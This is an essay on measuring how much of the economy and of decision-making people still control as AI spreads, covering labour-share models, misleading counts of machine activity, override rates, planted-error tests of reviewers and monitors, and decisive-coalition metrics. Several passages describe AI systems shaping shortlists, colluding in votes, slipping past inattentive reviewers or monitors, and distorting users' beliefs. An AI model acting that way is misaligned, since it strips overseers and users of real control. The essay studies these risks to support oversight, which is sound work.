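Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would happen to the labour share if computers could do every job. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work. In his model, the amount of work of kind *ω* that the economy completes is

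$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where *L(ω)* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q(ω)* is the compute, and *α(ω)* is how much compute it takes to replace one unit of human work.

The model has four main assumptions. Every *α* eventually becomes finite, so enough compute can eventually do any job. The supply of compute grows without limit. Output has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so the economy makes as much output as it can and pays labour and compute what an extra unit of each would add to output.

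Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, which may include producing energy, unless that work becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work, which might include arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Human labour is limited, so leaving a bottleneck entirely to people would eventually hold back growth and make automation worthwhile. From then on, a worker in that job is worth only the compute she saves. If replacing her takes five units of compute, no employer will pay her more than the price of five units. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but a similar cap limits their pay, because employers would otherwise automate those jobs too.

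If all work is bottleneck work, the labour share becomes

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers and *Q* is the compute the economy has. Let *H* be 10. The labour share is 50% when *Q* is 10, 5% when *Q* is 190, and 0.1% when *Q* is 9,990. Human work has not become less productive along the way. Restrepo shows that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, because workers could otherwise produce more by forming a zone without AGI and working as they used to. Individual workers can still lose when a machine learns their particular job.

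How soon the share would become small depends on how fast compute grows. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. His lowest figure for a human worker is 10¹⁵, so eight billion people would amount to 8 × 10²⁴. Compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match them.

The result also changes if one essential job stays beyond machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with output

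$$Y = A\,X_c^{\,1-\beta}\,X_p^{\,\beta}$$

where *X_c* is cognitive work and *X_p* is physical work. If machines take over the cognitive work but only people can do an essential physical task, the labour share settles at *β*. With *β* = 0.2, workers would keep 20% of income however much compute there was. That particular number depends on the form of the equation, but the example shows how much Restrepo's conclusion relies on his first assumption.

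Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept that a weaker version of this assumption might be enough, because an economy may be able to grow without limit after automating only some tasks. They have more doubts about the other assumptions. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth, and a model with constant returns to labour and compute alone leaves them out. Growth in compute may also slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though chips for parallel computing kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not receive what their work adds. Scarce materials or slower growth in compute would slow or stop the fall in the labour share. Shareholder power could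 make the fall steeper, or lead to an economy where people live on transfers that the labour share doesn't count.

### Two economies with a labour share of 5%

In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of compute, but the equations don't determine who those owners are or whether they can direct what they own. For example, suppose two invented countries, Arden and Brill, each have an income of 200. In each, people earn 10 by working, and AI systems generate the other 190.

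In Arden, people own all the data centres, directly or through pension funds and the state. They understand roughly what the AI systems do and can redirect them. In Brill, people have only their wages. The AI systems there belong to companies that no human owns or can instruct, and these companies spend their income building more data centres.

| Figure | Arden | Brill |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 5% | 5% |
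| AI's share of income | 95% | 95% |
| Capital that humans own | 100% | 0% |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | 60% | 5% |
| Income that humans can redirect | 100% | 5% |

Labour's share and AI's share don't distinguish these countries. Ownership and consumption do better, but small changes to the example would make them fail too. If Arden's people decided to put almost everything into a huge railway, their consumption could fall to 5% while they still directed the whole economy. Brill's companies could leave human names on the share register and pay households an allowance of 110 out of the 190. Human ownership would then be 100% on paper and consumption would be 60%, the same as in Arden, though nobody in Brill could change what the data centres did.

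The last row also has a weakness. Brill's households would choose what to buy with the allowance, so income that humans can redirect would rise to 60% as soon as the payments began. But the companies could stop paying the following month, and the households could not prevent it.

### What a usable proxy would have to record

Arden and Brill differ in who can change how the money is spent, so a usable proxy should start from payments, including investment, rather than types of income. For each payment, statisticians would need to know the amount, who set its purpose, who could have redirected it, how quickly, and what they would have lost by doing so. They would also need to know whether that person had enough information to make a real choice. To classify Brill's allowance correctly, they would need to know who could cut off the money that funds it. They would also need to report investment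 separately from consumption, because the data centres that Brill's companies build this year will affect who directs its economy later.

No agency could check every payment, but it could check a sample. Suppose it drew 1,000 payments at random, each with a chance of selection proportional to its size, and interviewers found that people could have redirected 700 of them. The agency would estimate that humans can redirect 70% of spending, give or take about three percentage points. For some of the payments, it could ask the owner to order a harmless change and see whether it happened.

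Disagreement among interviewers would probably cause larger errors than sampling. A company that no human directs might also have nobody able or willing to answer, and if the agency dropped such companies from the sample, its estimate of human control would be too high.

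## Why counts of machine activity mislead: trading volume, web traffic and generated code

Companies and researchers already count what machines do, and using their totals is faster than interviewing people about a thousand payments. Programs make most of the trades in American shares, bots request more web pages than people do by some counts, and AI writes most of the new code at one leading AI company. Anyone who treats these figures as the machines' share of control will usually overestimate that share, often by a lot.

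Counting actions amounts to setting every weight in the formula for *S* to 1 and setting *h*, the degree of human direction, to 0 whenever a machine carried out the action. Equal weights are wrong if most of the machine's actions are tiny, or if it reverses them a moment later. If a person fixed the rule beforehand, it is also wrong to set *h* to 0. For example, a thermostat that switches a boiler on or off 40 times a day takes 1,200 actions in a month. If the resident touches the dial once that month, the thermostat has performed 99.9% of the actions, but the house is still at the temperature the resident chose.

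### Trading volume

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of an order. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that algorithms accounted for about 70% of share trading in the United States and more than half of futures trading. It found lower shares in other regions' stock markets. However, a later IMF note describes algorithmic trading as dominant in India, according to Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*.

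Suppose all the assets in a market are worth 1,000 units, and 10 units' worth change hands each day. Programs account for 6 of those 10 units. They sell most of what they buy within minutes, so they hold only 1 unit overnight. Their share is therefore 6/10 = 60% of trading volume but 1/1,000 = 0.1% of holdings. Over a year of 250 trading days, they trade 1,500 units, more than the whole market is worth, while still holding only 1 unit overnight.

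The volume figure also depends on how trades are counted, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If programs place 60% of all orders and orders are matched at random, 84% of trades have a program on at least one side (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and 36% have programs on both. An analyst could report 36%, 60% or 84% as the machine share of the same market.

Real holdings show the same imbalance. The IMF found that exchange-traded funds whose portfolios AI constructs and adjusts held less than $1 billion in total, far below 0.01% of the value of American shares, and that money belongs to the funds' investors. The programs behind the 70% mostly trade for banks, hedge funds and other firms that people own.

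Many of these programs also carry out decisions that people have already made. If a pension fund's managers decide to buy 100,000 shares in a company, one large order could push up the price, so a program might split it into 1,000 orders of 100 shares. A count would record 1,000 machine actions, although the managers chose the company, the quantity and probably the deadline.

Algorithmic trading is also a wider category than AI. Trading firms on the Euronext exchange told the Dutch market regulator that 80% to 100% of their algorithms used machine learning explicitly or implicitly, but the IMF cautions that this may include programs that only generate a signal for another system or a person to act on. Most of the firms that the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI that generates and executes trades without human oversight, and they expected to keep a person involved for another three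 to five years, especially in large investment decisions. These accounts date from 2024 and come from the firms themselves, which have an obvious reason to reassure an official body. Even so, the accounts make it implausible that machines directed 70% of the American stock market in any sense that matters for *h*.

The 0.1% figure can also mislead, because recent trades set the price at which everyone else values their shares. In the example, if the programs' trades push prices down by 9%, the holders of the other 999 units lose about 90 units on paper, even if none of them has traded. Programs can therefore matter much more than their holdings suggest, at least while the price stays down.

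### Bot traffic

A bot is a program that sends requests to websites automatically. Bots made up 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to the *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, which owns the security company Imperva. Thales classed 40% of all traffic as "bad bots", such as programs that test stolen passwords, and 13% as harmless automation. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for millions of websites, put bots at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026.

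These two figures measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own customers. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) points out that Imperva counts traffic to the applications it defends, where bots concentrate. Fastly, another network company, attributed only 29% of traffic to bots in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*.

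The unit of counting matters as much as the sample. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the page's text and then its images, fonts and scripts. A crawler, a bot that collects content from site to site, may take only the text. Suppose a page consists of one text file and nine other files, and it gets 60 visits from crawlers and 40 from people. If the crawlers take only the text, they make 60% of the requests for the text but 13% of the requests for all files (60 of 460). This probably explains most of the gap between Cloudflare's 57.5% and the 33% that TechnologyChecker gives for the second quarter of 2026. TechnologyChecker's figure also comes from Cloudflare but covers all requests. Neither figure counts visits or the time people spend, so someone who reads an article for twenty minutes adds only one request for its text.

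Companies also have to decide which requests came from bots. Their systems catch programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern, but can miss an AI agent that operates an ordinary browser. Detection systems also wrongly obstructed between 7% and 15% of real traffic in a University of Bamberg study cited by Osmonbekov. Better detection can look like growth in bot traffic. Thales reports that the AI-driven bot requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots during the year.

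Cloudflare and Thales both sell protection against bots, so they gain when website owners worry about bots. That is a reason to check the claims they make about their counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced in June 2026 that bots had overtaken humans for the first time. But Cloudflare's review of 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025) had reported that bots other than AI bots made half of all requests for web pages at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than humans. That puts the human share at 43% in January 2025. It was 47% that December and 42.5% in June 2026. Unless Cloudflare changed its method in between, bots were already ahead in January 2025, and the human share was nearly the same in June 2026.

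A total for all bots also combines largely unrelated programs, which need to be kept separate when estimating human control. Many bots are ordinary scripts that check whether a site is running or try passwords on it. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI bot. Crawlers collect pages for indexes and for training models, fetchers look something up because a user has asked a question, and agents carry out tasks with several steps, such as comparing flights. Prince, however, says "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing and that the choice of word depends on whether the speaker approves, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*.

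AI bots made an average of only 4.2% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to Cloudflare, which counts Google's crawler separately. Most of these bots were collecting training data. At its peak, crawling for training was 32 times as large as crawling to answer users' questions. Thales likewise found that crawlers made up 85% of the AI traffic it could detect, while fetchers, which retrieve pages in response to users' requests, made up 15%.

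Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing fast, though from a low base. Osmonbekov reports that the company HUMAN Security measured a rise of 7,851% in a year, or roughly an 80-fold increase. If agents started at one request in 100,000 and other traffic stayed the same, that increase would take them to about one in 1,250.

People can direct harmful bots as fully as useful ones. A thief who runs a password-testing script directs it as much as a librarian directs a program that checks for broken links, so both programs have a high *h*. The owner of the website under attack has a serious complaint, but it concerns what another person is doing.

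Fetchers can raise the bot share of web traffic without anybody losing control. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen notes that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Suppose a woman who used to open three pages to choose a washing machine now asks an agent, which opens 20. Machine requests have replaced hers, but she still decides what to look for and what to buy. She may have lost some control if the agent steers her towards a particular brand, but it could do that with one request as easily as with 20, so the traffic count doesn't show whether she has.

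### Code and articles

Companies that develop AI also report how much of their code it writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and internal systems in May 2026. Both figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools, and both combine routine tests with the few lines that decide who can read customers' data.

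The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposals for tracking disempowerment fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. In its example, everybody could use AI to write all their code without being disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be pleased that it was doing so much valuable work for them.

Compilers are a precedent for AI-generated code. Programmers rarely write the instructions that a processor carries out. They write in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into those instructions. Machines have written nearly all software for decades if we count instructions. Programmers gained power from this because each of them could build far more.

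The comparison between AI code generation and compilation has limits. A compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer specified, whereas an AI system given a one-line request has to choose the design, the checks and how to handle errors. A programmer who would have made those choices herself may not notice that the system has made them for her. If she reads the code and changes what she dislikes, she has probably gained control over the outcome, but if she can't follow it and accepts it because the tests pass, she has lost some, even though the AI-written share is the same in both cases.

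The post suggests looking at how people use the AI, for instance through interviews. One sign of lost control would be that people can no longer predict the important features of what a system does. In the post's example, an artist with a particular picture in mind is empowered if she can make that picture, while prompting present image generators is closer to picking from a selection. More options alone don't solve this, because even a remote control for the universe would give its owner very little power if none of the buttons had labels.

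It also proposes testing for rubber-stamping by sending reviewers cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. One commenter replied that this would catch many failures but would favour the kinds testers already expect. The test would also miss reviewers who spot a problem but respond slowly, or who keep quiet because they fear legal liability.

Counts of AI-written text also mislead because people read some texts far more than others. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of new articles since late 2024. But it classed 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results as human-written. If readers mostly find articles through search, AI's share of what they read was much smaller than its share of what websites published. Detectors make errors, however, and can't show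 whether an editor chose the subject and corrected the draft.

### When machines act faster than people can respond

Small, reversible actions can still add up to something important if they happen before anyone can intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. According to a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American share and futures trading, a fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

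High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, even though there were few real buyers. The people who set it up had in effect used trading volume as a proxy for demand, which failed when they most needed it.

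The exchange's software then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from those shortly before the crash, but investors who had sold at a smaller discount had to accept the loss. A measure of overnight holdings would have shown almost nothing unusual that day.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, and outside investors had to rescue it. According to the SEC, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so that server ran an obsolete function. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff could not find the cause quickly, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. Its managers owned the machines and had the right to stop them, but they were not directing the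 machines during those 45 minutes.

The damage in such a case depends on the speed of the activity and on how long people take to respond:

$$D = r \times d \times T$$

Here *r* is the number of actions per minute, *d* is the average loss from each and *T* is the number of minutes before somebody stops the machine. Knight made roughly 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of about $115 on each, which comes to $460 million over 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the server after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million. The thermostat takes 40 harmless actions a day and could run unattended for years.

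For this reason regulators try to shorten *T*. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) recommends reviewing circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp price move, in case AI causes new flash crashes. The halt is automatic, but it gives people time to think.

A count of machine actions therefore measures control best when the actions are similarly important, their effects last, and the machine uses its own judgement in choosing them. If a welfare office settles 1,000 claims of similar value a day, and software judges 900 of them with no official reviewing the results, 90% is a reasonable first estimate of the software's share of control over those decisions. The same percentage of trading or web traffic would be a much weaker measure of control.

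Counts can also put an upper bound on how much of the output people check. Suppose AI writes 50,000 lines of code a day at a company with five reviewers, who can each read 2,000 lines a day carefully. Together they can read at most 10,000 lines, so at least 80% of the code goes in without a careful human reading, whatever the company's approval policy. The reviewers might still keep control by reading the riskiest fifth and testing the rest. But if the AI's output doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, they can read only a tenth.

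## Measuring who makes decisions and who can overrule them

Finding out who made each decision in a set, and who could have changed it, is a more direct approach than counting a machine's actions. This is difficult because most decisions have several stages, and a different person or machine may be in charge of each.

### The stages of a decision

Suppose a city has to choose which roads to resurface this year. Software sets the options by examining photographs of 9,000 stretches of road and picking out 200 that might need work. It then recommends the 40 worst, as many as the budget allows. The city engineer approves the list by signing it. The software carries out the decision by booking contractors and closing roads. If a resident complains that her street is worse than one on the list, the software decides whether to reverse the choice.

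The software handles four of the five stages here, but the city's records would show that a human made all 40 decisions, because her signature is on them. How much control she has over them depends on what she can do when the list reaches her. She has a good deal if she knows the roads well, asks about missing ones and sometimes sends the list back, but very little if the list arrives an hour before the contractors' deadline.

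The stages that matter most vary from case to case. Setting the options matters a great deal when there are thousands of candidates, because nobody can approve a road that never made the list. The power to reverse a decision matters most while mistakes are easy to undo, which for a road means before it is resurfaced. An engineer who could cancel any booking until the day before work started, and who heard about complaints in time, could leave the earlier stages to software and still direct the result.

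### What a percentage of decisions leaves open

To calculate what percentage of decisions AI makes, someone first has to list the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to Claude or the user. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

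The human share of all the decisions depends on how they are grouped and weighted, as well as on those two figures. Suppose a session has 5 planning decisions and 45 execution decisions, and the user makes 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Her share is (3.5 + 9) / 50 = 25%. If the model had grouped the 45 execution decisions into 5 larger ones, her share would have been (3.5 + 1) / 10 = 45%, though she would have done the same things. Keeping all 50 decisions but giving each planning decision ten times the weight of an execution decision produces 46%. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed metric for major corporate decisions has the same problem.

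The study also gives a reason not to treat every delegated step as lost control. A typical instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions by Claude, while one from an expert in the task set off 12. Experts were also more likely to achieve what they set out to do.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades whole pieces of research and development work instead of separate decisions. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more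 than 90% was at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5, where the system would also have to identify the problem and deploy the solution itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

At AL4 a person still chooses the task and supervises, so the 26% is not the share of Anthropic's research that Claude controls. The scale also doesn't distinguish a supervisor who studies every result from one who glances at a summary. The rise since February is striking, but part of it could be a threshold effect. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have moved them all up to it.

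Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overestimated AI's contribution would have inflated the result. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders have little to check the index against. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on this kind of automation as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evidence may improve if it does.

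### Decisive coalitions

Crediting each decision to one party works badly when several parties have a say. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks instead at which groups could settle a decision. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

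The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of actors whose agreement is enough to settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would leave it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive but not minimal, because the remaining three would still be a majority if one left.

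Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They argue these metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, so researchers could use them to compare domains and notice when a decline speeds up. They also describe three ways AI can erode human agency. People can lose their roles in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain decision-making power alongside people (enfranchisement), or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

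Suppose the city has a five-person committee that must decide by majority whether to repair, replace or close an old bridge. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human.

**Removing people.** Software takes over the inspections and cost estimates, and the city abolishes two of the committee's five seats. Settling a question now takes any two of the remaining three members instead of three of five, so there are three minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. By itself, this concentrates power among fewer people without giving any to machines. The human share falls only if the software also starts settling questions that used to go to the committee.

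**Adding AI systems.** Now suppose the city keeps all five people and also gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority is four out of seven, which makes 35 minimal coalitions. Five of them contain only people, 20 contain three people and one AI system, and ten contain two people and both AI systems. People fill 100 of the 140 places in these coalitions, or 71%. Three people who agree now need a fourth person or an AI system to win a vote. If both systems run on the same model and always vote together, they need only two of the five people to win. If the committee had six AI systems instead of two, the systems could win every vote by voting together, even against all five people.

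**Controlling the agenda.** In the last version, the five people keep all the votes, but an AI system draws up a shortlist of two options for them. Two members like repair best, then replacement, then closure. Two others like replacement best, then closure, then repair. The fifth likes closure best, then repair, then replacement. A majority therefore prefers repair to replacement (3–2), replacement to closure (4–1), and closure to repair (3–2). The AI system can get any of the three results without casting a vote, by choosing which option to leave off the shortlist. If it leaves off closure, the committee repairs the bridge. If it leaves off repair, the committee replaces the bridge, and if it leaves off replacement, the committee closes it.

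The system has complete power here because the majority preferences form a cycle. But even if all five members liked the same option best, the system could keep them from choosing it by leaving it out. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

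The metrics detect agenda control only if the AI system counts as a member. Counting only voters gives the same ten all-human coalitions as before. But no option can win unless the AI system lists it, so the system can also be counted as a participant that must agree to every result. Each minimal coalition then consists of three people and the AI system. People fill 75% of the places, but only the AI system belongs to all ten coalitions, so it has a veto that no single person has.

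| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Places filled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Five people and two AI systems | 35 | 4 | 71% |
| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting only votes | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting the AI system's consent | 10 | 4 | 75% |
| One AI system that settles everything | 1 | 1 | 0% |

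The last row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as irreversible and suggest monitoring how far away it is. The number of coalitions alone can't show that distance. A mayor who decided everything herself would also be a single minimal coalition, but the human share of control would be 1. To tell her apart from the AI system, researchers also have to look at who is in the coalition.

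### What coalition counts leave out

Counting coalitions doesn't solve the problem of weights. A committee that chooses the colour of park benches has the same ten minimal coalitions as one that commands an army, so anyone combining the two counts still has to decide how much more the army matters. The counts also treat every coalition as equally likely to form, so three members who have never agreed count as much as three who always vote together. The standard voting power indices, which measure how often an actor's vote would change the result, don't correct for this either.

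Outside committees and parliaments, it can be unclear what the coalitions are. No voting rule determines the price of bread or which songs become popular. An analyst could model customers as a coalition that can make a bakery change its recipe, but the result would depend heavily on how many customers the analyst assumed that would take.

The composition of a coalition can also be misleading about who directs it. An AI system with a seat on the bridge committee might follow voting instructions that the residents of one district can change at any time. Those residents would then direct the seat, although a count of humans and machines would put it on the AI side. The opposite mistake is to treat a human member's signature as human control when that member signs whatever the software recommends. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence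 in decisive coalitions in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. A law requiring one human signature would formally meet such a requirement even if the signer never read the document.

### What an override rate can show

Boudreaux suggests in the RAND interview that researchers track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. Override rates are the easiest of these to calculate, since many organisations already record approvals and rejections, but they are hard to interpret. The rate is

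$$O = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

where *p* is the fraction of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and *f* is the chance that she rejects a right one.

Suppose two insurance companies each use AI to recommend how to settle 10,000 claims, and their reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. At the first company, the AI gets 125 claims wrong and the reviewers catch 100 of them. At the second, it gets 2,000 wrong and the reviewers also catch 100. Both companies have an override rate of 1%, but the first has a reliable system and attentive reviewers who miss 25 errors, while the second has an unreliable system and inattentive reviewers who miss 1,900.

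A company can tell these cases apart by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers reject. Out of 200 planted errors, reviewers at the first company would catch about 160 and those at the second about 10, giving estimates for *d* of 80% and 5%. Dividing the 1% override rate by *d* gives an AI error rate of 1.25% at the first company and 20% at the second. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the reviewers rarely reject good recommendations.

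Anthropic ran a test like this on the approval of commands. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it acted. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading the requests.

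For the test, an outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. For these testers, at least, a high approval rate mostly reflected inattention.

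The result probably overstates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have tired of the task faster than people would tire of a project they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for human review. It was replacing permission requests with auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and risky) approves or blocks each command. Still, at 13.6%, real developers could do several times better and still miss half of such commands.

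The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only 6 of the commands it allowed, and 110 got past both. Auto mode hands approval to software, but someone who doesn't want her database deleted may be more likely to prevent that with the classifier than by answering the requests herself. She can still switch it off, but she no longer routinely looks at commands, and if the classifier got worse after an update, she might have no way of noticing. Planted errors would be as useful for regularly testing the classifier as they were for testing people.

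Anthropic's monitoring of its own research agents has the same ambiguity. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an online monitor checked their actions before they took effect. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 in total. This could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detected it. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and only about 50 of those reached a person. Employees also see the agents' work in other ways, so human oversight at the company extends beyond these 50 cases.

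### Time to review and a second opinion

Review time limits scrutiny, as does the number of reviewers. If the city engineer signs off 40 roads in 20 minutes and a proper check takes ten minutes per road, she can have properly checked at most two.

Queues are informative for the same reason. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A queue suggests that code is still waiting for someone to look at it. If the queue disappeared without any new reviewers or better tools, the most likely explanation would be that reviewers had started to skim.

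Neither measure shows how far a recommendation changed what the reviewer would have done. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. To measure this effect, an organisation could take a random sample of cases and have reviewers record their own choice before they see the AI's recommendation. Suppose they pick the same option as the AI 60% of the time when they choose first, but approve its recommendation 98% of the time when they see it first. The recommendation then seems to change the outcome in about 38% of cases. Some of these changes will be improvements, so interviewers could ask the reviewers afterwards what changed their minds.

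This test would miss agenda control if the AI also drew up the options, because a reviewer can't override an omission. An organisation could test for this by removing a good option from some of the lists and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

### Stepping in instead of approving each step

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs that experienced users do this. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work following each instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

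The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users had changed how they exercised control, though they would seem to have given it up if only approvals were counted. But not every interruption is an override. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were meant to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The study also can't show how many problems users failed to notice. Measuring that would again require planted errors.

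Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where checking was probably harder. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

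Claude made these classifications, and the figures cover only agents that run on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't see whether a customer has someone check the results later, so the 73% could be too low. It could also be too high as a measure of control, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading counts as being in the loop. The 0.8% is a share of actions, so an irreversible transfer of a company's savings counts the same as an email to a customer.

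### When the adviser shapes the choice

None of these measures shows whether an AI adviser has shaped what the reviewer believes and wants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

By one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Relying on a machine or letting someone else decide disempowers her only if it distorts what she believes, values or does. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she still gets where she wants to go.

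The researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For example, confirming a user's delusion that the government was plotting against him counted as severe potential for reality distortion. The potential for action distortion was severe when the user handed over many decisions and actions across different parts of life.

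Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues also looked for actualized disempowerment, in which, for instance, a user adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, or regretted following the AI's advice. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. In some cases of actualized action distortion, people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me." They had pressed "send" themselves, so a record of who approved the message would have shown a human decision.

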